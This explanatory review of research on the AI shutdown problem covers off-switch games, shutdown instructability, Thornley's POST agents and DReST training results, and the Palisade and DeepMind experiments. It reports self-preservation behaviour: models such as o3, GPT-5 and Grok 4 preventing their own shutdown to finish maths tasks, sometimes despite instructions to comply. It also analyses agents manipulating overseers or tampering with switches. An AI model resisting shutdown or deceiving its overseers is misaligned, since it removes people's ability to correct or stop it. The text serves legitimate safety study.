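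A shutdown button is a last resort, so Carey objects to one that works only if the programmers got the agent's beliefs and reward function right. He would prefer a small module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides the agent, with code simple enough to verify rigorously. Even if other parts of its design were wrong, the agent would need to have no incentive to damage the module and some small incentive to keep it. Carey considers it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, but does not describe one. The compensated agents failed on the same requirement, that the agent should want to keep the module.

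### Answers the agent has reason to doubt

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, leaves the agent's model of human values unchanged and questions how the agent learns from what people tell it. In his main example, adapted from one of Russell's, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 90 per cent of the time, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

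The margin of 0.5 depends on Alice's answer always matching her preferences. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. If the answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε. Rob does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. In Russell's own version the booking is worth between −40 and 60, and by the same calculation Rob does better to ask until about 31 per cent of answers are misleading. At any error rate above zero, an agent that is confident enough stops deferring.

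Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likened deferring to gathering free information, which a standard theorem shows can never make a rational agent expect to do worse. Neth points out that an agent that defers, unlike one that only gathers information, gives up the option of overruling the answer. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would be willing to listen to Alice if it could still choose afterwards, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

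Neth doubts that AI agents will meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because the information might mislead it. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated agent would know that its updating could go wrong.

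An agent with good reason to think a person is mistaken arguably shouldn't defer to her, and Neth agrees that this looks acceptable if the agent starts with reasonable beliefs. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, since the agent would defer and people could correct it. If deference depends on the agent's initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard.

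Thorstad is more optimistic about the cases that matter most to him. He argues that an emphatic request to stop is a credible sign of catastrophe, so many agents would expect to do better by obeying it. An example helps show where he and Neth differ. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that its action is worth +10, and believes that people give the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. After a request to stop, it is still 84 per cent sure. If being wrong would mean a loss of 10, the expected value of carrying on is about 7, so the agent carries on. If being wrong would mean a loss of 500, the expected value is about −72, so the agent stops, although it would have acted if nobody had objected.

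High stakes therefore support Thorstad's view, provided that the agent's model includes the catastrophe as a possibility. This condition can fail, as it does for Carey's faulty agent, which calculates that the worst outcome is the best one.

### When the person and the agent see different things

The person in the original game knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption while keeping a perfectly rational person who shares the agent's goal. In their main example, an agent has obtained some code to delete a person's files. The code works on either an old or a new version of her operating system. The agent can see which kind of code it has but not which system she runs, and she knows her system but can't see the code. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code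 has these values:

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, her best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average result of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She keeps the same rule, and the average rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best plan for both of them, the agent therefore bypasses her half the time, even though she makes no errors and the agent has no reason to distrust her.

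If the agent could tell her which code it had, she could make the right decision every time and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Partial communication does not guarantee this. They construct a game in which letting the agent send one more message changes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

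Giving the person more information can also make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks when she knows only the first digit of her version number. Knowing the full number makes a better plan possible, in which the agent runs one kind of code without asking and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3. At the extreme, an agent that knows everything the person knows, including her preferences, never needs to defer to her.

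Garber and colleagues argue that these plans are still a concern, even though they produce the best results for the person by definition, because the payoffs in such a model may not capture everything she cares about. They acknowledge that they don't know how often examples like theirs arise in practice.

Their analysis keeps the assumption that asking does not reduce the payoff, which Freedman and Gleave (2022) had shown to be necessary for the original game's main results. In the example with +10 and −10, an agent that is 60 per cent confident will ask unless asking reduces the payoff by more than 4, while one that is 99 per cent confident will ask only if the reduction is below 0.1. Busy people might well lose more than 0.1 by answering a capable agent's questions.

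Nayebi built his ranked scores for an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) observes that his design doesn't need the agent to be uncertain about preferences, because it ranks deference above the task. In the file-deletion example, such an agent would always ask. This would make its deference dependable, but if it couldn't tell the person which code it had, it would average 1 instead of 1.75.

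### Shutdown instructability

The off-switch game starts from the agent's reasoning and asks whether it leads to deference. Carey and Everitt start from the behaviour that people need and ask what it would guarantee. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

1. It is obedient: if a person requests a shutdown, the agent and any other agents it has created shut down with probability 1.
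2. It ensures vigilance: the person requests a shutdown whenever she should, given what she knows.
3. It is cautious: shutting it down would not, on average, leave her below a neutral level of utility, which they set at 0.

The second condition makes the agent responsible for the person's vigilance, so an agent that deceives her into not pressing the button fails it. The third condition rules out an agent that has made itself indispensable.

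Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions is beneficial, meaning that the person's expected utility is at least 0. When carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and the caution condition guarantees that always stopping has an expected utility of at least 0. The proof makes no assumption about the agent's goals or whether it maximises anything, so it avoids Neth's objections to theorems about idealised reasoners.

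They contrast this with shutdown alignment, in which an agent stops whenever it should, whether or not anyone has asked. Their chatbot could achieve this by manipulating its user into giving the wrong instruction and then doing the opposite. She gets the right outcome if the chatbot has read her values correctly. If she came to care only about being obeyed, the same behaviour would be worth −1 to her, compared with 0 if the chatbot were switched off. An obedient agent that ensures vigilance would still serve her after this change, provided it didn't make her less vigilant.

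CIRL aims at shutdown alignment, because its agents try to do what the person wants and follow orders only as a means to that. Carey and Everitt show that if such an agent is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't shut down indiscriminately and remains unsure of the person's values, it can reliably stop at the right times only by keeping her vigilant and doing what she says. The result covers only the requests she would actually make, and an agent that has become sure of her values may disobey.

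The guarantee covers only the average outcome, so individual outcomes can still be bad. It also allows manipulation that brings large enough benefits, such as an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. And it applies to an agent paired with a particular person, so an agent that is safe with an attentive engineer may not be safe with a distracted one.

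Carey and Everitt propose producing shutdown-instructable agents by choosing the policy that performs the task best among those that satisfy the three conditions. But checking for vigilance and caution requires knowing the person's true utility function. Designers who knew it could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. In practice, they would have to rely on approximations. For example, other AI systems could debate an agent's plans in front of the person to keep her informed, and penalties for irreversible effects could make the agent more cautious. Carey and Everitt leave open whether such methods come close enough to meeting the conditions, and their proof requires vigilance with probability 1.

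### Whether trained systems have the required uncertainty

The off-switch argument applies to a real system only if the system represents several possibilities about what people want, gives each a reasonable probability, and treats a shutdown request as evidence about which is true. Current training methods give little reason to expect this. Developers commonly show people pairs of a language model's answers, ask which they prefer, and train a second model to predict their choices. They then use the second model's predictions as the reward for training the language model.

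Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, find two problems with this method. First, standard neural networks predict a single value for each answer, with no measure of its uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when people's judgement is imperfect, an agent stays under human supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about people's utility. Second, the method forces people to choose between answers even when they consider them incomparable. They may then choose differently on different days, which makes them look less rational than they are and so gives an agent less reason to defer to them.

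Besides relying on uncertainty to solve the shutdown problem, they would give a shutdown instruction strict priority over every other task, which makes their proposal similar to Nayebi's.

The assistant in *AssistanceZero* (2025) comes closest to being a trained system with explicit uncertainty about a person's goal. It helps to build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which house the person has in mind. It chooses from more than 20,000 possible actions and narrows down around 10^400 possible goals by watching what its partner does. The researchers tested it with a simulated human partner on houses it had not seen in training. This shows that assistance games can work on a much larger scale than the one-step off-switch game. But the assistant is unsure only about which house to build, and the researchers chose a range of possible goals that always included the right one,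 which nobody can do for human values in general.

No one appears to have shown that a widely used language model has the required uncertainty. Neth notes that nothing in the design of such models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, let alone to doing so over a range of possible human preferences. Seeing a model stop when told would not be enough, because it might have learned to follow that instruction without treating it as evidence of what people want. A more informative test would vary how reliable the person giving the order seemed and how confident the model was in its task. If the off-switch argument described the model, the model would become less likely to stop as the person seemed less reliable or as its own confidence rose, although whoever holds the switch would probably prefer a model that stopped every time.

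## Agents with no preference between a shorter and a longer run

An agent that defers to people because it is unsure what they want may stop deferring once it becomes sure. Thornley proposes training the agent to have no preference about how long it runs, so that it would give up nothing to prevent or cause a shutdown. This approach doesn't depend on what the agent thinks of the person giving the order. It also avoids the result of his earlier theorem that even weak conditions can lead an agent to interfere with its switch.

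### Why the slightest preference is enough

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or make somebody more or less likely to press it. He proves that the agent will reliably make a press less likely if it prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from a shutdown, and more likely if it has the opposite preference.

Suppose the chance of a press is 10 per cent if the agent tries to prevent it, 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, and 90 per cent if it tries to cause a press. The expected values are then:

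| Action | Chance of a press | Staying on is worth 10, shutdown 0 | Staying on is worth 0, shutdown 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 9 | 1 |
| Leave alone | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Cause | 90% | 1 | 9 |

Leaving the button alone is never the best choice. A tiny preference has the same effect as a large one. For example, if staying on is worth 10 and a shutdown is worth 9.9, preventing the press is worth 9.99, while leaving the button alone is worth 9.95.

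The numbers are only an illustration, because the theorem doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility. Thorstad sets out the six assumptions it does require:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
4. It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes it considers equally good.
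5. It plans by predicting what it would choose at the next step.
6. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Thornley also shows that patient agents will give up more reward to manipulate the button. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step until it stops, and values each step at a fixed fraction of the one before. The steps after the current one are together worth 1 to the agent if the fraction is 0.5, 9 if it is 0.9, and 99 if it is 0.99. Preventing the press lowers the chance of a shutdown by 40 percentage points, so these agents would give up to 0.4, 3.6 and 39.6 respectively to do it. Long projects need patient agents, so the agents people would most like to use also have the most reason to interfere.

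### Giving up one kind of preference

The theorem does not apply to an agent that lacks a preference between staying on and shutting down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only between Same-length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the sequence of an agent's actions and their results, from start to shutdown. For example, a POST agent that makes paperclips prefers making ten in one hour to making five in one hour, but has no preference between making five in one hour and making ten in two hours.

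"Preference" here describes how the agent chooses. The agent prefers A to B if it always picks A, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks A and sometimes B.

A POST agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, but it doesn't consider them equally good either. If it considered five paperclips in one hour exactly as good as ten in two hours, and also exactly as good as twenty in two hours, it would have to consider ten and twenty paperclips in two hours equally good, which it doesn't. So the agent can't rank runs of different lengths at all, and adding one paperclip to either run needn't make it prefer that run. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete.

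Compensated agents are indifferent in the stricter sense, so shutting down must be worth exactly as much to them as continuing to run. For a POST agent, the two values do not have to be equal, because they are not on a common scale.

### From POST to ignoring the chance of shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that picks at random between run lengths need not pick at random between allowing a shutdown and resisting it, because outside training no action guarantees a particular run length. Resisting might leave a 1 per cent chance of an early stop and allowing it a 99 per cent chance, but both lengths remain possible either way. A competent agent will always treat both lengths as possible, whichever action it considers. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no later evidence could raise that probability, and the agent would accept a bet that ruined it if that length occurred.

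POST alone doesn't determine how the agent chooses between such gambles, so Thornley adds several further conditions. The most important is that an agent with no preference among some outcomes won't give anything up to change the odds among them. He imagines a customer at an ice cream shop where the spin of a wheel decides the flavour. A customer with no preference among the flavours will turn down the server's offer to bias the wheel for a dollar. Thornley expects ordinary training to produce this behaviour, since an agent sent to fetch coffee would waste its user's money if it paid the barista to hand over one of two identical cups rather than the other.

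He proves that an agent meeting these conditions is neutral, meaning that it never pays to shift probability between run lengths. In his example, a paperclip-making agent can allow a shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| Action | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Chance of stopping late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
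| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown at each run length separately. Allowing it yields one more paperclip at both lengths, so the neutral agent always allows it.

This comparison doesn't settle the choice when one action is better for short runs and another for long ones. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, under which the agent adds up each action's expected utility at every possible run length and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 immediately, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Taking the dollar scores 1 for a short run and 1 for a long run, a total of 2, while investing scores 0 and 3, a total of 3, so the agent invests. Trainers can give some lengths more weight than others, but the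 agent's actions don't change the weights.

The agent behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do will change their chance of dying at any moment. If that chance is small, the person still works and saves, but puts no money or effort into staying alive. The agent doesn't need this false belief, because it can know that it could avoid a shutdown and still have no reason to use that knowledge.

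Thornley sees an advantage in neutral agents over compensated agents, which act as though nobody will ever press the button and so may start a long project when a shutdown is almost certain. A neutral agent can give proper weight to the chance of stopping early. It is harder to get a neutral agent to repair a broken button. If the repair uses resources and its only effect is to make a shutdown signal more likely to arrive, the agent won't make it. Designers would have to train the agent to value repairs for their own sake, which POST permits because it doesn't restrict preferences between runs of the same length.

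### Where a neutral agent might still resist

Thornley's proof covers every situation in which resisting shutdown takes resources that the agent could have used for its goals. He thinks resisting almost always does, and he discusses the exceptions.

An agent might prevent shutdown by accident, for example by building its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient. Several independent switches would make this unlikely. An agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley expects it to copy itself, because copying is easy, and the copies would be neutral too. Producing a capable agent that wasn't neutral would probably take a new training process, which people could watch for. But an agent could hand work to another developer's model, which might not be neutral.

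A more awkward exception arises when surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence of the agent's own power. In the paperclip example, suppose the agent reasons that if it resists and is still running later, it must be powerful enough to make ten paperclips. Resisting then yields 0 on a short run and 10 on a long one, while allowing the shutdown yields 1 and 3. With equal weights the totals are 10 and 4, so the agent resists. Thornley answers that surviving after almost no effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a feeble attempt to a serious one. In his numbers, the feeble attempt raises its chance of surviving from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent.

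The coin toss that made the compensated agents fail also causes some trouble for neutral agents. Suppose a toss decides which of two projects an agent gets. The dull project earns 2 and always runs to the end. The promising one earns 5 if it runs to the end, but four times out of five its operators will stop it early, when it has earned 2. Most long runs are then dull ones, and long runs earn 2.5 on average. If the agent builds a robot in advance to protect the promising project, so that the operators stop it only one time in five, long runs earn 3.3 on average. Short runs earn 2 either way, so a neutral agent builds the robot if it is free.

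With equal weights, the agent won't do so if the robot costs more than about 0.4. It also won't spend anything to resist once it has seen the result of the toss. Thornley adds that a neutral agent spends nothing extra on concealment, so if a visible robot is even slightly cheaper than a hidden one, the agent builds the visible one and people can intervene. These answers make serious resistance unlikely in the cases he describes, but they depend on what the agent's options cost, which designers can only partly control.

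### Training agents with DReST

To produce POST agents, Thornley and his collaborators devised a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same situation many times, and earns less for a run length it has already chosen often. In the experiments the agent collects coins, and the reward for each coin is:

reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1.
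- i is the number of the current run.
- n is how many earlier runs had the length the agent has now chosen.
- k is the number of lengths available.
- c is the value of the coin.
- m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the short one ten times in a row. On the eleventh run, (i − 1)/k is 5. Choosing the short length again makes the exponent 10 − 5 = 5, which multiplies the reward by 0.59. Switching to the long one makes the exponent 0 − 5 = −5, which multiplies the reward by 1.69. Every run looks the same to the agent, so it can't alternate between lengths, and its best policy is to choose each one half the time. Dividing by m means a perfect short run earns as much reward as a perfect long run, even if the long run offers more coins.

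The researchers score the results with two measures:

- Neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)
- Usefulness = Σ p(l) × C(l)/M(l)

Here p(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l, C(l) is how much it collects on average in runs of that length, and M(l) is the most that any policy could collect. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run. With two lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1 for Neutrality, one that splits 90 to 10 scores 0.47, and one that always picks the same length scores 0. Neutrality measures only how evenly the agent chooses between lengths, so a high score doesn't establish that the agent would refuse to give up coins for a longer run.

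### Results in gridworlds

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) first tried DReST on simple agents in gridworlds, small boards that an agent crosses one square at a time. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral, but they were too simple to test whether the behaviour carries over to new boards.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues tested this with neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). The boards contain walls, coins of different values and a button that delays shutdown. On one board, the run ends after two steps, which is enough to reach a coin worth 2. An agent that goes to the button first gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4. A perfectly neutral and useful agent would go for each coin half the time.

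They trained agents with two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each, and repeated the training five times. The baseline agents received a reward equal to the value of each coin. On boards that none of the agents had seen, the average scores were:

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, baseline | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, baseline | 0.000 | 0.635 |
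| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

An agent that chose one length about 79 per cent of the time would score 0.747 for Neutrality, as these agents did, so their choices were clearly random but far from evenly split.

Cullen and colleagues had not expected the DReST agents to be more useful than the baselines. The baseline agents did better on the training boards, and the researchers suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those boards. The comparison also favors DReST because Usefulness ignores how many coins were available in the chosen run. An agent that always delays shutdown and collects three of four available coins scores lower than one that collects the only coin available in a short run.

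The DReST agents overtook the baselines on unseen boards within 10 million steps, even though they played each board 32 times. That repetition could have made training much slower, because the agents saw fewer different boards in the same time.

### Results with language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice questions about similar boards. On 1,000 new questions, a model trained with the ordinary reward always chose the long run with the better coin. The DReST model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run the other 564 times.

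The models then answered 100 questions in which they could influence a human overseer to make a longer run more likely. The ordinary model did so 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. This is a large reduction, but a model that had simply learned to choose between two options at random would get about the same result. Thornley predicts that a neutral agent will refuse to influence the shutdown whenever doing so means giving something up.

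A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests that prediction directly on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 questions about jobs such as writing a policy memo, in which the model chose between better and worse results on shorter and longer runs. They then tested the models on new kinds of job, and after that on 500 questions of a type not used in training, in which the model could give something up to change its chance of an early shutdown.

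In one example, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60 per cent chance of stopping early, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40 per cent chance of stopping late, with a draft that scores 9. It can spend time reducing the chance of an early stop to 30 per cent, but the drafts would then score 3 and 8. Interfering would raise the average score from 6 to 6.5 but lower the score at each run length, so a neutral agent should decline.

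| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Usefulness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

DReST did not merely make the models' answers more random, because both models ended well below 50 per cent on the questions about paying, and Llama had started below it. Training on choices between fixed run lengths moved them towards refusing to pay, as Thornley predicted, even though nobody had trained them to refuse. This is the best evidence so far that his argument applies to trained systems as well as idealised ones.

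It is still well short of "never". The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. A system that always took the most likely answer would almost never interfere with its shutdown, but one that drew its answers at random according to those probabilities, as chatbots often do, would interfere in a fifth to a third of cases.

Three sets of control questions tested whether the models had learned the right rule. Qwen favoured influencing the shutdown when this improved the result at each run length, was nearly indifferent when it made no difference, and mildly disfavoured it when it made the result worse. Llama was reluctant to influence the shutdown even when this would have improved its work, so it had apparently learned something closer to a general aversion to influencing shutdown. Thornley fears that models will learn this kind of imprecise lesson when trainers penalise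 tampering directly.

In all the language-model experiments, the models chose among lettered options, with no task under way and no switch to interfere with. The researchers plan to test agents that operate computers. *ShutdownMod*, which Thornley co-wrote, examines whether existing models stop when told to, but not whether DReST would make them more likely to stop.

### An agent that changes its mind when asked

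Thorstad objects that the original theorem describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. He adds a step to the model in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

If the agent takes the request as a warning, the value of staying on might fall from 10 to −20. With the same chances of a press as before, preventing a press is then worth −18, leaving the button alone is worth −10, and causing a press is worth −2. The theorem still holds, but the agent now prefers to be shut down.

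The request may also undermine the theorem's sixth assumption, that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. An agent that cares about people's wishes may start to mind tampering once someone has asked it to stop.

Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't by itself show that such an agent would ignore an urgent request. But both changes come after the request, and his own definition of the problem also requires that an agent not prevent people from making one. An agent that respected people's wishes in general would presumably not prevent requests, but one that had learned only to obey explicit orders might prefer not to receive any, and the theorem applies to that agent until somebody gives it an order.

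Thornley offers POST as a backstop in case an agent doesn't learn to care enough about people's wishes, but the two approaches also work well together. The fact-finding agent's aversion to tampering, worth 3, was too weak once a full run yielded 100 facts. A neutral agent with the same aversion compares outcomes separately for each run length. Leaving the switch alone gives it 50 rather than 46 if it stops halfway, and 100 rather than 96 if it finishes. It therefore leaves the switch alone however high the stakes are, as long as it sees some chance of either length whatever it does. More generally, Thornley says that even a weak and patchy aversion helps, because it makes resisting less attractive.

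This answers Thorstad only if POST is easier to instil reliably than concern for what people want. Thornley thinks it is, because trainers can observe the length of a run and reward it accurately, and because the rule is simple enough to carry over to new situations. He and his co-authors have not yet compared the two. Llama's mistakes on the control questions suggest that even a simple rule can be learned in a distorted form.

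### The safety tax

Thorstad argues that POST has a high safety tax, which is the performance lost by making a system safer. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 10, an agent that always chooses the long run collects 10. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and collects 5.5 on average. It still gets the maximum Usefulness score, because it collects everything available at whichever length it picks. If the long run yields 1,000 coins, the neutral agent averages about 500. With ten possible lengths, where only the longest is worth much, it loses about nine tenths of what it could have collected.

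Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he is better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect a parked car for $10. Refusing is a mistake because the car's owner would rather pay and keep the windscreen intact than save the money and find it smashed. The neutral agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so by its own standards it makes no mistake. But the agent's owner does have that preference, and still loses the coins.

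A stronger reply is that the agent tosses coins only in training. In deployment, every action leaves every run length possible, so a neutral agent has no reason to choose at random between long and short runs. It can invest for the long term, and its operators can let it run for as long as they like. Thornley also defines shutdown narrowly, as the arrival of a particular signal. Being hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown, so a neutral robot will still wait for a gap in the traffic.

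The reply removes the loss in Thorstad's example when people decide how long the agent runs, but the loss can be larger than he says when the agent has to act to get more time. Suppose the agent can either pick up a nearby coin or spend that step asking its operators for a longer run. A longer run yields 10 more coins, and asking raises the chance of getting one from 10 to 90 per cent. The agent gets 0.9 × 10 = 9 coins on average if it asks and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 if it doesn't. But at either length it has one more coin if it doesn't ask, so a neutral agent never asks.

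Designers could avoid this by not counting an expired time limit as a shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* suggests the opposite for training. Companies could let agents request more time or spend resources to stay running, and use DReST to make them neutral about how long they run. The more kinds of stopping the training covers, the more often the agent will give up time its users would have wanted it to have. Measuring how much neutral agents achieve in total, rather than for a given run length, would settle the size of the tax, but *Towards Shutdownable Agents* leaves this to later work.

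Neutral agents are also reckless, as Thornley points out. In his example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing makes a shutdown 99 per cent likely, and working makes it 1 per cent likely. The user can expect about $100 if the agent works and about $3 if it steals. But stealing earns a dollar more than working whether or not the agent is shut down, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to value theft less and repeat the process for each new fault. This works for faults that people can recover from. Until they correct a fault, though, the threat of a shutdown doesn't deter the agent, because it has no preference about when it stops.

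## The experiment that announced a shutdown in the middle of a task

Theorems about idealised agents can't settle whether existing models resist being stopped, so researchers have tested the models directly. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research ran the best-known test. They reported it in 2025 and published a journal version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, in 2026. Frontier LLMs are the most capable large language models of their time.

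### Maths problems and a shutdown message

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Each model ran a command to fetch the next problem. Partway through, the model received a message that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model went on to answer later problems, which meant it had prevented the shutdown. Failed attempts to prevent it did not count.

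OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when their instructions didn't tell them to allow it. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and had given them no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

He finds the effect of further instructions more surprising. An instruction to comply with a shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task left the rate at 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

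These models date from 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations, so the rates are weak evidence of how current systems behave. The dispute over what caused the behaviour still matters because the same question comes up with every later test.

### A counter-experiment with clearer instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in July 2025, they rebuilt the test and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if its next action was to run the command that would shut it down, which was a stricter measure than Palisade's. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

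| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that a shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown announced only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

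The 7 per cent in the first row looks worse than it is, because under the strict measure a model fails if it hands in its answers early or looks around before complying. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

Gemini's written reasoning pointed to the same explanation. Whenever the model failed to comply despite an instruction to allow a shutdown, its reasoning cited a need to finish the task or at least keep its progress. In 89 per cent of those failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Sometimes the model ran no command, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. For this reason, the clearer instructions explained how to comply as well as setting a priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results therefore can't separate the effects of these two changes.

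### Survival or an unfinished task

If a model resists shutdown because it values its own survival, it should still resist to some extent when given clear instructions, resist more when threatened with replacement, and continue resisting after it has finished its task. If it resists because it is trying to finish its task and can't tell which instruction takes priority, it should stop resisting once someone specifies the priority or lets it finish, and the threat of replacement should make no difference.

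All the results for Gemini, o3 and o4-mini fit the second explanation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda think models could still have a mild preference for survival, but that this test can't measure it because models react so strongly to small changes in wording. They regard the behaviour as a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm.

The Palisade researchers agreed with much of this. They replied that they had never attributed the resistance to a general motive to survive and also thought it came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. But they had found that telling models to prioritize shutdown did not stop all of them from resisting. The two sets of results are compatible, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, the model in which resistance was hardest to remove. Wording also explains part of the difference, since Palisade's clarified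 instructions worked less well than Rajamanoharan and Nanda's in the latter's version of the test.

The Palisade researchers cautioned that someone who tries enough prompts will find one that removes almost any behaviour, and with more effort can probably find one that produces it. The length of the search therefore matters, and they had found the resistance in roughly the second set-up they tried.

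The theory predicts that a system will resist shutdown because its task is unfinished, which may be a less alarming cause than a wish to survive. Russell's coffee-fetching robot, for example, avoids being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. One critic made this point in the comments on Google DeepMind's post, arguing that the models had recognised that a shutdown would interfere with their goal but gave more weight to explicit instructions. On this view, "ambiguity" is the wrong word for what happened, and the reasoning will become more common as developers train models on longer tasks.

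One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a model can reason this way about a single assigned task without having a general tendency to preserve itself. If the goal comes from the prompt, a sentence in the prompt can limit it. The critic replied that a model would be just as worrying if it worked out anew in every session that staying on was useful, and that nobody could write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task.

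They also disagreed about how unclear the original instructions had been. Another commenter asked whether someone taking a maths quiz would hide their pen after agreeing to let anyone take it. The reply compared the test to an escape room, where a player told that picking up the key will end the game might well assume that this is part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning supports the comparison, but people may also have to stop an agent during an emergency, in circumstances that look strange to the agent.

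Clear instructions solve the problem only if somebody has foreseen it. A defender of the DeepMind interpretation conceded that a general instruction to follow the user's intent would probably not have stopped the behaviour, because the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such an odd situation. Instructions may also be less effective against goals that a model acquired in training. When a commenter suggested repeating the test with such a goal, one of the researchers expected the model to resist shutdown more strongly.

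### Whether the result extends to catastrophes

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. He gives four reasons why the Palisade study provides little evidence about whether they would do so when their actions would lead to a catastrophe.

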